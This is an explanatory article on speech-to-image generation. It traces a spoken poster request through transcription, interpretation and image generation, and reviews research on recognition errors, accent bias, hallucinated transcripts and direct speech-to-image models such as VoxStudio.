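# Can AI systems that turn spoken requests into images be relied on to follow intent?

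## How a spoken request becomes a picture

In speech-to-image generation, an AI system makes a new picture from a spoken request. The system combines speech processing and image generation, which were developed separately. Speech recognition software transcribes the request or, in more recent systems, a model processes the sound directly. A large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, usually then interprets the request and writes instructions for an image generator. The generator, a model trained on very large numbers of captioned pictures, makes the image.

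Many people already have both voice input and image generation on their phones. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026), the launch page for its current voice system, reports that more than 150 million people a week talk to ChatGPT through features like voice and dictation. Mediasat's *OpenAI’s new Images 2.6 model can create animated GIFs* (2026) reports OpenAI's count of 4 billion pictures a week. Neither figure shows how many pictures begin with a spoken request, and most published tests of image generators use typed prompts. Anyone judging whether a spoken request will produce the right picture therefore has to combine measurements of separate steps.

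### One request, followed through

Suppose a person says to a phone, "Make a poster with a brown pear, no, two brown pears, left of a blue vase, no flowers in it, and write Flour and Salt at the top."

The microphone turns the voice into a stream of numbers, thousands of air-pressure readings a second. Software then converts that stream into either a transcript or an audio encoding. A transcript is the text that speech recognition produces from the request, and it can contain errors such as "flower" for "flour". An audio encoding is a series of number lists, each representing a short stretch of sound, that can carry pitch and timing as well as the words.

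Some part of the system then has to interpret the request. It must work out that "no, two brown pears" replaces the first pear rather than adding two more, that "in it" refers to the vase, and that "Flour and Salt" is lettering, so the poster doesn't need a bag of flour. In many systems, a language model then expands or changes the request, a step known as prompt rewriting. The text that the image generator finally receives is called the prompt, and the generator turns it into an image.

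The finished poster could match the words spoken, the prompt or the intent, and people often confuse these. A perfect transcript of the words contains both "a brown pear" and "two brown pears", so an image that matched the words literally could show three pears. The prompt may differ from the transcript. If the language model writes "a brown pear to the left of an empty blue vase", an image with one pear satisfies that prompt completely. Faithfulness is the degree to which an image satisfies what its prompt states, so the one-pear image is perfectly faithful even though it is wrong. The intent is what the person wants the picture to show, including what they did not say. For example, the poster might be for a bakery window, with lettering that has to be readable from across the street. Most tests score faithfulness because a tester can compare an image with a written prompt but cannot do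 the same with what the person had in mind.

### Three designs

A cascade first transcribes the speech and then passes the text to an image generator, usually through a language model. Engineers can test and replace each part separately, and the user can read the transcript to see where things went wrong. But the later stages never receive anything the transcript leaves out. The first ChatGPT Voice was a cascade for conversation, with one model to transcribe, one to compose a reply and one to speak it, and OpenAI now says that information could get lost between them. *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI*, by two OpenAI engineers (Uberti and Malkani, 2026), adds that the chain ignored tone and pacing. This matters a little for the poster, because a listener recognises "no, two brown pears" as a correction partly from the pause and the stress, and a transcript keeps at most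 a comma to mark them.

A direct speech-to-image model, such as the research system VoxStudio, generates the image from a numerical encoding of the audio, without a transcript. Such a model could in principle use a hurried or gentle tone of voice to shape the picture. But the user has no text to check. If someone asks for a vase with no flowers and the image shows a vase full of them, it is hard to tell whether the model failed to recognize the words "no flowers" or failed to draw what they describe.

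An omni model is a single model trained to accept and produce several kinds of data, such as text, audio and images. It typically converts all of them into tokens, small units that it can process in a single sequence, so it can still have access to the audio of the request while it produces the image. The request therefore doesn't have to be turned into text first, although a developer can still have the model write a description before it produces the image. A model called "omni" may also accept speech, pictures and text but return only text, in which case it needs a separate generator to produce images.

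### How the generators work

Diffusion models learn to remove noise. In training, a program takes a picture x₀ and mixes it with random noise ε, in amounts that range from a light grain to pure static:

x_t = √ᾱ_t · x₀ + √(1 − ᾱ_t) · ε

Here t is the noise level, and ᾱ_t falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t rises. The network receives the noisy picture, the noise level and an encoding of the caption, and training adjusts it until it closely estimates ε, the noise that the program added. To make a new picture, the system starts from pure noise and runs the network repeatedly, often a few dozen times, removing part of the estimated noise at each pass. Many systems do this on a compressed version of the picture and expand it to pixels at the end. The prompt influences every pass, but no step counts the pears. The whole picture develops at once, and its broad layout tends to settle before its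 fine detail.

Autoregressive models build a picture piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence. A separate program first learns to compress pictures into a sequence of tokens z₁ to z_N, each of which stands for a visual pattern from a fixed list. The main model then learns to predict each token from the prompt and from all the tokens before it, which gives the whole picture a probability of

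p(z₁, …, z_N | prompt) = ∏ p(z_i | z₁, …, z_{i−1}, prompt)

To generate an image, the model picks the first token at random according to its predicted probabilities, then the second given the first, and so on, and a decoder turns the finished sequence into pixels. If the order runs from top to bottom, the model produces the words "Flour and Salt" before either pear. It can take earlier tokens into account when it picks later ones, but an early mistake usually stays. Language models use the same method, so it suits omni models well.

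Designers also combine the two, for instance by using an autoregressive model to determine the content and a diffusion model to render it. Outsiders often can't tell which method a commercial product uses. When OpenAI released Images 2.0 earlier in 2026, The Next Web's *OpenAI’s new image model reasons before it draws* reported that the company declined to say whether the model was diffusion, autoregressive or a hybrid. OpenAI did describe a planning stage, in which the model works out the composition and the spatial relations between objects before it generates the image. Whatever the method, generation normally involves random sampling, so the same prompt gives a different picture each time.

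### What the current assistants do

In mid-November 2026, ChatGPT offered three voice options, which OpenAI's help page *ChatGPT Voice* calls Live, Advanced and Standard. Standard transcribes speech before it generates a response, so it is a cascade. Advanced is the older real-time voice mode. OpenAI plans to retire Standard and Advanced on 11 December 2026, leaving only Live.

Live runs on a voice model that takes in audio continuously, even while it talks, but does not generate images. OpenAI's *GPT-Live 1*, the specification of the developer version, lists audio and text as inputs and outputs and marks images as unsupported. The voice model delegates harder work to a second model, and OpenAI's developer guide to delegation includes image generation among that model's tools. OpenAI's announcement for developers describes the second model as a text model, such as GPT‑6 Astra. A spoken request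 for a picture is therefore converted to text before any image is generated, so for this purpose the system is a cascade with a more capable first stage. The consumer pages say that Live works with images in a chat and explain how to attach one, but not how Live makes one. It is reasonable to infer that ChatGPT's own Live option works the same way as the developer version, but these sources don't confirm it.

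For the hand-off, the guide gives developers a sample instruction that warns the second model that transcripts "can contain mistakes, unfinished phrases, and later corrections" and tells it to ask about an unclear detail instead of guessing. According to the guide, interrupting the conversation also does not stop work already under way, so an application has to discard the results of an outdated request itself. If the voice model delegates the poster request at "a brown pear" and the speaker then says "no, two", work on a one-pear poster may already have started. Older turn-based systems had a cruder version of this problem because they treated silence as the end of a turn, so a pause after "pear" could end the request there. In Live, as Uberti and Malkani explain, the newest message in the written record stays provisional, and its text, timing and speaker can all change as more speech arrives.

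ChatGPT also has Dictation, which records a request, shows the transcript for editing and then sends it as ordinary text. OpenAI recommends it to people who want to review their words before sending, and warns that Voice transcripts are not verbatim. Dictation is the only one of these ChatGPT options that always shows a person the transcript before the system acts on it.

Google's assistant, Gemini, also makes pictures from speech. According to Jetstream's blog report *Gemini Live* (2026), Google announced image generation and editing in its voice mode on 5 June 2026. The user turns on the camera, shows the phone a subject and gives the instruction. TechRadar's *Gemini Live just got a major upgrade* describes a later voice model, Gemini 3.5 Live, which in the Mac app can call on other Gemini models in the background to generate images from spoken instructions. This is again delegation, but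 the article's description doesn't specify whether text or an audio encoding passes between the models. Its successor, Gemini 4 Live, is already in the Gemini app and completes multi-step tool calls while it keeps talking, according to Google's *Introducing Gemini 4 Live and Gemini 4 Live Translate*. None of these accounts describes a direct speech-to-image model in a consumer assistant.

OpenAI's current image model is Images 2.6, which the company confirmed in posts of 4 November 2026 , reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Images 2.6* (2026). Developers get two versions, Flare for speed and Sunburst for higher quality and consistency across edits. They can also adjust a setting called complexity, which Mediasat describes as control over how much the model plans a scene before generating it, with the medium and high levels meant for images with many elements or constraints. The poster could be one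 such image. The release came two months after OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Images 2.5* (2026), dated 8 September, which promised a model more likely to keep the requested composition and details as instructions grow more specific, but gave no success rate.

Google's line of image models is called Nano Banana. The original came out in August 2025, a Pro version that November, and Nano Banana 2 on 26 February 2026 (Raisinghani, 2026, *Nano Banana 2*). Google DeepMind's *Nano Banana 2 Lite* identifies a lighter model as Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite Image. In November 2026, Google DeepMind's *Nano Banana* still presented the family as its image range and described it as built on Gemini, the company's general-purpose model.

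Safety checks can also block a request. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, the safety document for the September model, describes a policy check by a language model before the request reaches the image generator, a second check on the input text and pictures, and a third on the finished image. In an automated test of Sunburst, these safeguards blocked 21.9% of prompts. The testers wrote those prompts to provoke forbidden images, so the figure doesn't measure how often the system refuses harmless requests.

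The makers test their voice models with speech, but on tasks other than making pictures, so the results don't measure how often spoken picture requests succeed. OpenAI had people compare conversations of five to ten minutes, and tested its models on science questions, web search and telephone support. Google reports that Gemini 4 Live scored 79.6% on Tau Voice v2, a test of voice agents, compared with 65.1% for its predecessor.

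### What it would mean to rely on one

For a cascade, the chance that every step goes right is a product:

P(success) = P(words right) × P(interpretation right, given the words) × P(image right, given the interpretation)

Suppose, for illustration, that the transcript is right 95% of the time, the interpretation is right in 90% of the cases where the transcript is, and the generator draws a correct prompt correctly 70% of the time. All three steps then succeed in 0.95 × 0.90 × 0.70 = 0.5985, or about 60%, of runs. The true share of correct posters can be somewhat higher, because a later step can repair an earlier error. For example, a language model that receives "flower and salt" may restore "Flour" from the context. A direct speech-to-image model has no transcript to score, so a tester can measure only the whole path at once.

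The 70% also depends on what counts as right. The poster has eight constraints, or requirements that can each be checked: exactly two pears, brown pears, a vase, a blue vase, pears to the left of the vase, no flowers in the vase, lettering that reads "Flour and Salt", and lettering at the top. Suppose, still with invented figures, that the generator meets each constraint 95.6% of the time and that failures are independent. Its average score is then 95.6%, but its strict score, the share of prompts for which every scored constraint is satisfied, is 0.956⁸, or about 70%. A maker could truthfully advertise either score, but someone who has to print the poster needs the strict one. In practice, failures tend to cluster in difficult prompts, which would narrow the gap between the two scores.

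If an image generator follows a correct prompt 70% of the time, the chance that three independent attempts all succeed is 0.70³, or about 34%, while the chance that at least one succeeds is about 97%. A designer who picks the best of three images will therefore find the system dependable, but a shop that prints whatever it produces will not. Generating more images from the same prompt repeats only the last step, so it can't fix an earlier error in the words or their interpretation. In the invented example, both are right 85.5% of the time, so the share of requests that end in a correct image can't exceed 85.5% unless somebody notices the mistake and says or types the request again.

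Tests with typed prompts remove the first factor, and most of the second when the prompts are plain and complete, so they estimate the 70%.

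## Speech recognition errors that change the picture

A speech recogniser cuts the sound into overlapping slices, typically 25 milliseconds long and starting 10 milliseconds apart, and measures how much energy each slice has at different pitches. A neural network called the encoder turns those measurements into lists of numbers. In Whisper, a widely used recogniser that OpenAI released in 2022, another network called the decoder then writes the transcript one word or part of a word at a time, much as an autoregressive model builds a picture.

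The decoder bases each choice on the sound and the text so far, so it tends to write "a blue vase" rather than "a blew vase", although the two sound identical. For the same reason, it can produce fluent text when nobody has spoken. Live dictation adds a voice activity detector to estimate which stretches of sound contain speech, and a formatting step that may turn "seven" into "7".

### Word error rate

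To score a transcript, a program lines it up with the correct text using the fewest possible edits. It then counts the substitutions (wrong words), deletions (missing words) and insertions (extra words):

word error rate = (substitutions + deletions + insertions) / words spoken

The rate can exceed 100%, because extra words count as errors too.

Suppose the poster request begins "Make a poster with, uh, a brown pear", which brings it to 29 words. If the recogniser gets any one word wrong, the error rate is 1/29, or 3.4%. Dropping the "uh" doesn't change the picture, but transcribing "flour" as "flower" misspells the bakery's sign, and losing the "no" before "flowers" puts flowers in the vase. Some tests delete fillers such as "uh" before scoring, but they still count a lost "no" the same as a lost "the".

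Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues give the most current figures in *Beyond Word Error Rate* (2026). In October and early November 2026, they streamed recorded speech to eleven live dictation systems, including OpenAI's and Google's. Most of their English results come from 106 messages read aloud by one team member. On the 73 messages recorded in a quiet room, error rates ranged from 3.7% to 9.8% of the words spoken, with OpenAI's GPT-Live-Transcribe at 5.0%.

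If each word of the poster request had an independent 5% chance of being misrecognized, all 29 would be right in 0.95²⁹, or about 23%, of attempts. Only about a dozen of the words determine the picture, and those would all be right in 0.95¹², or 54%. Both estimates are probably too low, because errors cluster in difficult recordings, the words in this request are common, and the 5% includes harmless differences such as "seven" for "7". But the 95% in the earlier worked example looks too high for a request this long, unless a later step corrects most of the errors.

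### Wrong words

"Flour" and "flower" are homophones for most speakers, so the recogniser has to use context to choose between them. "Pear" and "pair" pose the same problem. Words that merely sound similar can also be confused. *Seeing What You Say* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2025), which presents the VoxStudio model, includes a spoken caption about a bagel on a grassy field in which the model confused the bagel with a Beagle. It also reports a recording in which the reader stumbled over "graffiti" and the recogniser wrote "giraffe", so the transcript described a traffic sign with a giraffe.

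Accuracy on names is harder to measure because names make up so little of ordinary speech. In the messages that Mansoor and colleagues used, only 183 of 10,776 words were names. GPT-Live-Transcribe got 90.2% of name words right and 95.7% of other words. Deepgram's Nova-3 had the widest gap, 81.4% to 91.1%, and it was the only gap that stayed statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons, but it added only about 0.2 percentage points to Nova-3's overall error rate.

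Those scripts used fairly familiar names, such as Maria and Notion. *How to Recognize New Words* (2026) describes a persistent weakness in recognizing words that are rare or absent in the training data. *Mind the Gap* (2025), which tested versions of Whisper on spoken encyclopaedia text, found that they transcribed dates well but place names, product names and titles of works badly. Someone who wants a title on a poster therefore needs a stricter measure than word error rate. *Speech LLMs are Contextual Reasoning Transcribers* (2026) uses one, the entity error rate, which counts a name as wrong if any word in it is wrong.

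The most common errors with numbers are in format. Mansoor and colleagues found that GPT-Live-Transcribe wrote 45% of the numbers that were digits in the script as words, while two AssemblyAI models turned 41–42% of number words into digits. The systems had recognized these numbers correctly, and an image generator should draw the same thing for "2 pears" and "two pears". Format does matter for lettering, since a sign for "Seven Sisters Bakery" could come out as "7 Sisters Bakery". These figures don't include misrecognized quantities, such as "fifteen" for "fifty", which would change the number of objects.

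### Missing words

On English spoken in quiet conditions, the eleven systems left out between 1.1% and 2.7% of the words in the script. The study doesn't report negations separately, but they are the most damaging words to lose in a picture request. If a system drops the "no" from "No flowers in it", the request means the opposite, and the remaining text looks normal.

Some speech recognisers make far more errors when people whisper. On quiet speech, Zoom's recogniser and GPT-Live-Transcribe had almost the same error rate against the script, 7.4% and 7.3%. On whispered messages, Zoom's rate rose to 34.7% and GPT-Live-Transcribe's to 8.8%. There were only 16 whispered messages, so Mansoor and colleagues repeated the test with recordings of 107 people reading a well-known passage, and got error rates of 25.0% for Zoom, 2.1% for GPT-Live-Transcribe and 1.1% for Gemini. Both AssemblyAI models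 also cut off at least the last three words of 4 of the 16 whispered messages, an error that would remove "at the top" from the poster request.

Sometimes the app discards speech before it reaches the recogniser. In one test, adding a voice activity detector to remove supposed silence before the audio reached Whisper raised the error rate on whispered speech from 10.1% to 51.4%. A user would blame the recogniser for the added errors, although the detector caused them.

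Every system in the study did badly with background speech. The test used audiobook sentences replayed through a loudspeaker in a room, with several people talking and a distant microphone recording. Error rates ranged from 38.7% to 94.9%, mostly because the systems missed words. Gemini returned nothing within 30 seconds for 67 of the 100 clips. For someone who wants a picture, an empty transcript is arguably better than a wrong one, since it can't lead to a plausible but wrong image.

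### Extra words

A speech recogniser can transcribe a request correctly and still include something the speaker didn't want, as in "a brown pear, no, two brown pears". Mansoor and colleagues therefore scored each transcript twice, against what the reader said and against the script, which stood for what the reader meant. The two differed in 85 of the 106 messages.

Some systems offer a setting that removes fillers, repeats and self-corrections. Google's Smart mode cut Gemini's error rate for English speech in quiet conditions, measured against the script, from 6.9% to 3.9%, almost entirely by leaving out extra words. The share of intended words that went missing rose only from 1.1% to 1.3%, so the setting seldom removed anything the person wanted. But when it does remove the wrong words, the language model that reads the transcript next can't see them. A verbatim transcript keeps both the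 original words and the correction, so the model can still work out which the speaker withdrew.

Speech recognition can also add words that nobody said. In 2024, Koenecke and colleagues used Whisper to transcribe more than 13,000 clips of people with and without aphasia, a language disorder that often follows a stroke. About 1% of the transcripts contained whole invented phrases or sentences, and 38% of these inventions were harmful in some way, for example because they described violence. Inventions were more common for speakers with longer pauses.

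Later versions of Whisper still have this problem. Zolkepli (2026), in *How to Reduce Whisper Hallucination*, tested large-v3 on 42 clips of an empty room, and it wrote words for 61.9% of them. For music the figure was 97.0%. These rates aren't comparable with Koenecke's 1%, because her clips contained speech. Published rates for clips without speech also vary. *Reducing Hallucinated Transcripts in Whisper via Hallucination Space Projection* (2026) cites a test by Barański and colleagues in which large-v3 returned text for 40.3% of such clips. Part of the variation comes from what testers count as a hallucination. In Zolkepli's test, large-v3 returned at least a full stop for every silent clip, so counting any output would give a rate of 100%.

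Whisper was trained on 680,000 hours of internet audio that nobody checked by hand. *Whisper Hallucination Detection and Mitigation via Hidden Representation Steering and Sparse AutoEncoders* (2026) explains that silence and music in this data may be paired with arbitrary text, so the model learns to associate them with text. "Thank you for watching" is a typical hallucination. If the speaker pauses after "write Flour and Salt at the top", a phrase like that could appear as lettering in the image.

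Training a recogniser on silence alone makes it miss too much real speech. A version of Whisper that other developers tuned this way wrote words on only 16.7% of Zolkepli's silent clips, but it recovered just 41.1% of spoken phrases. Zolkepli instead trained on both clips without speech, for which the correct transcript is empty, and synthetic recordings of the phrases Whisper tends to produce when nobody is speaking. His best model wrote words on 2.4% of silent clips and recovered 82.7% of spoken phrases, up from 69.8%. It still wrote words on 47.8% of real recordings without voices.

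### Two languages in one request

A bakery owner might give instructions in English but want the lettering in Spanish. Mansoor and colleagues tested a similar case with 100 recordings that each joined an English clip to a clip in another language. When only English was selected, Gemini, Deepgram and a self-hosted Whisper model lost the other language in 86–99% of recordings. Selecting both languages reduced this to 33–46%. GPT-Live-Transcribe lost the other language in at most 20% of recordings, even with only English selected. Both the language and the speaker changed between sentences, so the test doesn't show what happens to a foreign phrase in the middle of an English sentence.

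A recogniser can also write the right words in the wrong script. Qwen3-ASR, an open model, transcribed 17 of 20 Urdu clips mostly in Devanagari, the script of Hindi, although the team had selected Urdu. Zoom, which has no Urdu setting, transcribed 19 of the 20 in Latin letters. A reader may be able to sound out the result, but it would be useless as Urdu lettering in an image.

### Who gets the errors

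In 2020, Koenecke and colleagues tested recognisers from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft on recordings of Black and white Americans. On average, the recognisers got 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers, according to *TRIDENT* (2025). *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems* (2025) tested recognisers from four of those companies on speakers from the Pacific Northwest. The average error rates were 15% for white speakers, 20% for African American speakers, 21% for Yakama speakers and 23% for Chicano speakers. The gap between white and African American speakers was 10 percentage points for both Apple and Google, 2 for Amazon and zero for IBM.

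The gaps of 16 and 5 points come from recordings of different people, so they can't show that the gap has shrunk. Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) ran a better test in *Connecting the Dots*, using 16 recognisers from 2021 to 2025 on the same eight sets of English recordings. In each set they compared a standard accent with the accent that had the highest average error rate. The average gap ranged from 9 points, between southern British and Irish English, to 26 points, between mainstream American and Vietnamese-accented English. It shrank significantly over time in only two of the eight sets. One of those was the gap for Irish English, which widened again with the latest releases and returned to its historical average.

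Picking the worst accent in each set makes the gaps as large as possible. The recognisers also came from different teams with different aims, so a bad new release doesn't mean that any one product got worse. But the study undercuts the assumption that newer models fix the problem by themselves. Targeted training data seems to work better. *TRIDENT* reports that a large off-the-shelf Whisper got 89% of words wrong on Jamaican Patois, while a smaller Whisper trained further on recordings of Patois got 30% wrong.

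Differences between languages and dialects are larger still. In the tests by Mansoor and colleagues, most systems had error rates below 10% on European languages and Mandarin. Error rates ranged from 2.6% to 34.6% on Hindi and from 48.8% to 61.8% on Emirati Arabic. Arabic dialects have no standard spelling, so some of the counted errors may be acceptable variants. With 20 clips per set, small differences also mean little. Even so, 14 of the 20 Emirati clips had error rates above 30% on all eleven systems, so switching to another product would not have helped those speakers.

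Recent error rates for people with speech disabilities are scarce, and none of the studies described here gives a new one for a current assistant. *Dialect and Gender Bias in YouTube's Spanish Captioning System* (2026) notes that these speakers often face higher error rates, and the 2026 papers on invented text still rely on Koenecke's recordings of people with aphasia.

### Spoken instructions against typed ones

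To test models that process audio directly, researchers give them the same task in speech and in text. *Understanding the Modality Gap* (2025) calls the difference between a model's performance on the two versions the "modality gap."

Wang, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *InSerter*, report such pairs for several open models. On OpenBookQA, a set of multiple-choice science questions, they obtained these shares of correct answers:

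| Model | Spoken | Typed |
|---|---|---|
| DIVA | 25.5% | 76.7% |
| Qwen2-Audio | 49.5% | 67.9% |
| GLM-4-Voice | 53.4% | 61.1% |
| InSerter | 77.1% | 83.5% |

DIVA does no better than guessing among the four options when the test questions are spoken, although it answers many of them correctly when they are typed.

The same team built SpeechInstructBench to test whether models follow spoken instructions, such as a request to avoid certain words or to answer in capital letters. Its main English part has 432 requests. Speech software reads them aloud in a standard version and in versions with 13 regional accents, 80 kinds of background sound, varied emotions, or hesitations and false starts. One of the benchmark's scores counts a request as a success only if the answer obeys every instruction in it, much like the strict score for pictures. However, this score averages the results of a strict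 check and a more lenient one.

By that score, the team's own model, InSerter, satisfied 39.8% of standard requests and 36.4% of those with hesitations. DIVA's score fell from 27.6% to 19.2%. Accents and background noise made less difference, perhaps because synthetic voices are clearer than real ones. Counting individual instructions instead of whole requests, the team reports that its training method narrowed the gap between spoken and typed input from 23.3 points to 1.3. If that result holds for real voices, training can close most of the gap.

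One part of the benchmark closely resembles the correction in the poster request. It contains 250 English requests in which the speaker changes course, such as "Write a memoir about campus life. Hmm, change it to a graduation speech." InSerter followed the revised instruction 80.7% of the time, GLM-4-Voice 77.9% and Qwen2-Audio 48.6%. The language model GPT-4o judged the answers, and its judgments matched those of human judges on more than 92% of a random sample.

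All of these tests use text answers, not images, and models older than the current assistants. The tests show that a spoken correction can fail even when the rest of the request is simple, but they don't measure how often ChatGPT or Gemini would draw the extra pear.

### From a wrong word to a wrong picture

Saeed, Amr and colleagues (2026), in *Speak the Art*, warn that a cascade can pass on and compound its errors, but measurements of the effect on images are rare. An old one comes from *Direct Speech-to-image Translation* (2020), which used speech software to read out captions of birds and flowers, transcribed the speech with a recogniser called DeepSpeech, and gave the transcripts to an image generator. DeepSpeech got more than half the words wrong.

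The images were scored with the Fréchet inception distance, which measures how much a collection of generated images differs statistically from a collection of real ones, so lower is better. For birds, the score was 20.85 with the faulty transcripts and 15.03 for a similar generator that received the correct text. For flowers, the scores were 57.73 and 48.68, respectively. The faulty transcripts made the images worse, but this measure doesn't check whether a particular bird has the colour its caption asks for. A generator that drew a convincing yellow bird for every request for a blue one could still score fairly well if the collection as a whole had the right mix of birds.

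Lee and colleagues compared typed captions with Whisper transcripts as prompts and found little difference in the average scores. But an average can hide rare recognition errors that drastically change the picture. No published study appears to trace individual recognition errors through a current image generator and count the pictures they spoil.

### What a language model can repair

The language model that reads the transcript can often correct these errors before they affect the image. *A Design Study on Voice-based Interaction for Immersive Network Visualization and Analysis* (2026) describes a voice-controlled charting program in which a small language model checks each command for misheard words. The model is instructed to change "blew" to "blue" and "note" to "node", and to match anything that sounds like a layout to one of the program's three layout names. With so few possible commands,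 a misheard word usually has one obvious correction.

Bayes' rule shows when this should work. Assuming that the sound depends only on the words, the probability of a wording is

P(words | audio, context) ∝ P(audio | words) × P(words | context)

Homophones sound the same, so the model can only use context to choose between them. If the conversation has mentioned a bakery, "Flour and Salt" is much more likely than "Flower and Salt", and the model will probably restore it. But if the customer runs a floral bath salt shop called "Flower and Salt", an earlier mention of baking would push the model towards the wrong spelling.

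Language models can correct some of the names that speech recognition gets wrong, but not all. *RECOVER* (2026) used GPT-4o to correct names in Whisper's transcripts of company earnings calls, which raised the share of correct names from 79.0% to 87.4% and left about one in eight wrong or missing. *Improving Speech Recognition of Named Entities in Classroom Speech with LLM Revision* (2025) gave a language model names from course documents to choose from. For names that weren't in those documents, the word error rate after correction was still 23.6%.

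Numbers often have no helpful context either. A cake can have fifteen candles or fifty, so a model given only the transcript can't detect that the recogniser wrote the wrong number. A missing "no" is even harder to detect, because a vase with flowers is a more ordinary request than a vase without them. The system could request confirmation from the speaker, but only if something in the text looks doubtful. For an exact title, spelling it aloud or typing it is safest.

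## Models that generate pictures directly from the voice

Even a perfect transcript leaves out how the speaker said the words. Some researchers therefore skip the transcript and generate the image from an encoding of the audio. Lee and colleagues, who built the VoxStudio model, argue that speaking rate, pitch and emotional style could guide the mood and colours of a picture. They also want to avoid passing speech-recognition errors to the image generator.

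Wang, Qiao and colleagues had a different reason in an earlier paper, *Generating Images from Spoken Descriptions* (2021). They cite an estimate that half of the world's roughly 7,000 languages have no commonly used written form. A cascade can't help people who speak only these languages, because there is no standard way for the recogniser to transcribe their speech. Many written languages also lack a recogniser. Google's speech service covers 125 languages, according to Lee and colleagues.

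But training such a model requires many pictures with spoken descriptions, and Wang and colleagues found no large enough collection in any unwritten language. They trained and tested their model in English. VoxStudio also uses English, and Speak the Art, a 2026 system, uses English and Arabic. None of this work yet shows that the approach succeeds for an unwritten language.

### From S2IGAN to Speak the Art

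S2IGAN, which Wang's team introduced in 2020, has two stages. In the first, one encoder turns a spoken description into a list of 1,024 numbers and another does the same for a picture. Training adjusts the encoders until a description and its own picture produce similar lists. The pictures replace the transcripts that engineers usually use to train a speech model. In the second stage, a generative adversarial network, or GAN, turns the description's list into an image. A GAN trains a generator against a second network that learns to tell generated pictures from real ones.

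S2IGAN could follow simple changes in wording. When the team changed the colours in "a small bird with a red belly and blue wings", the belly and wings changed to match. It did worse with crowded scenes, where it often left out small objects such as ceiling fans. Some text-prompted generators avoid this by linking each word to a region of the picture. S2IGAN couldn't use that method because speech has no spaces to mark where each word ends.

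The team also tested the transcript route by running recordings of real people through a speech recogniser and giving the transcripts to AttnGAN, a generator that does link words to regions. To score both systems, they used each real picture to search the generated ones and counted a success if a match appeared among the 50 closest. On Flickr8k, a varied collection of photographs with captions that people read aloud, the transcript route succeeded 50.40% of the time and S2IGAN 16.40%. On pictures of rooms, the figures were 33.85% and 12.95%. But the two routes used different generators, so the gap doesn't measure the effect of skipping the transcript. Wang and colleagues call the transcript result an upper bound and not a fair comparison.

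Later systems used models that already connected pictures with language. SpeechCLIP+ builds on CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with written captions, and maps speech to the kind of encoding that a typed prompt would produce. TMT treats speech, pictures and text as different languages and translates between them. Its training included 15 million synthetic utterances, according to Lee and colleagues.

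Speak the Art, by Saeed and colleagues, also uses CLIP to train its speech encoder, but replaces the GAN with a diffusion model that works on picture tokens. The model starts from a 16 × 16 grid of blank or random tokens and can revise all of them at every step. On the Flickr8k recordings its success rate was 43.46%, far above S2IGAN's but below the 50.40% that the older AttnGAN achieved with transcripts. Its pictures were much more realistic than AttnGAN's, with a Fréchet inception distance of 31.15 compared with 84.08.

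Most of the improvement over S2IGAN depended on the new image generator. When the team used spoken captions to search real photographs, their new speech encoder ranked the right photograph first for 40.89% of captions, compared with 6.39% for S2IGAN's encoder. But connecting the new encoder to S2IGAN's generator raised the success rate for generated pictures only from 16.40% to 20.02%. Replacing that generator with the diffusion model raised the rate to 43.46%. S2IGAN's generator evidently couldn't draw much of what the new encoder extracted from the speech.

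A version of Speak the Art trained on two languages scored 43.26% with English speech and 41.95% with Arabic. Software generated the Arabic speech from translated captions, so that speech had none of the noise and hesitation of the English recordings.

### How VoxStudio works

VoxStudio, from November 2025, feeds spoken requests into Stable Diffusion 1.5, an existing generator that takes text prompts. Each request first passes through a speech encoder and a compression stage.

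The encoder, SONAR, turns the audio into a sequence of vectors, or lists of numbers. It normally merges this sequence into a single vector for the whole sentence, but Lee and colleagues removed the last layer to keep more of the words and the tone. VoxStudio produces no transcript, but it still depends on written language because SONAR learned to match speech with text of the same meaning. An unwritten language would need a different encoder.

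The sequence is too long to use directly. Whisper's encoder, which the team also tried, produces up to 1,500 vectors for 30 seconds of sound, while the text encoder in Stable Diffusion accepts at most 77 tokens. A small network that the team calls a speech information bottleneck merges neighbouring vectors until the sequence is one eighth as long:

M = N / 8

The team found that shortening the sequence by a factor of 8 gave the best balance between length and lost information. At that factor, Whisper's 1,500 vectors would become about 188.

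The compressed speech then enters Stable Diffusion through cross-attention, the mechanism that normally connects the picture to a typed prompt. At every denoising pass, each region of the unfinished picture compares itself with all M speech vectors and takes a weighted average of them:

attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) · V

Q holds a query for each region of the picture, K and V come from the speech vectors, and d is the length of a query. The softmax turns the comparisons of Q with K into weights that add up to 1. In principle, the region that will contain the vase can then draw mainly on the part of the recording where the speaker says "blue vase", even though nothing marks where those words begin.

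In the basic version, SONAR and the generator stay fixed and training changes only the bottleneck, which has about 50 million adjustable numbers. The training objective is the usual one for diffusion models, with the speech c in place of the caption:

loss = ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c)‖²

The model thus learns what kind of picture tends to accompany a recording, so how it handles tone depends entirely on its training examples. About 591,000 of these came from SpokenCOCO, in which people read aloud captions of ordinary photographs. Another 208,000 came from VoxEmoset, which the team made for this purpose. They took pictures labelled with enjoyment, anger, disgust, fear or sadness and had an AI model write captions that described the contents without emotional words. Speech software then read each caption in a voice that matched the label.

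### Direct speech against transcripts

Lee and colleagues gave Stable Diffusion 1.5 typed captions, then Whisper transcripts of the spoken captions, and compared the results with those of VoxStudio and the two earlier speech models on two measures, where higher is better. CLIPScore automatically measures how well a picture matches the caption text. Emotion accuracy is the share of pictures that an image classifier assigned to the emotion in the prompt.

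| System | Input | CLIPScore, SpokenCOCO | CLIPScore, VoxEmoset | Emotion accuracy, VoxEmoset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Typed captions | 31.14 | 31.70 | 60.81% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | Whisper transcripts | 31.08 | 31.57 | 60.41% |
| VoxStudio | Speech | 28.71 | 28.71 | 67.09% |
| TMT | Speech | 28.26 | 26.08 | 48.54% |
| SpeechCLIP+, retrained on VoxEmoset | Speech | 26.29 | 26.72 | 56.39% |

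On ordinary captions, replacing typed text with transcripts lowered the CLIPScore by 0.06, and replacing transcripts with direct speech lowered it by a further 2.37. Using speech directly avoids recognition errors, but on average it lowered the score far more than those errors did. VoxStudio's pictures were also less realistic than those from transcripts, with a Fréchet inception distance of 27.20 against 22.95.

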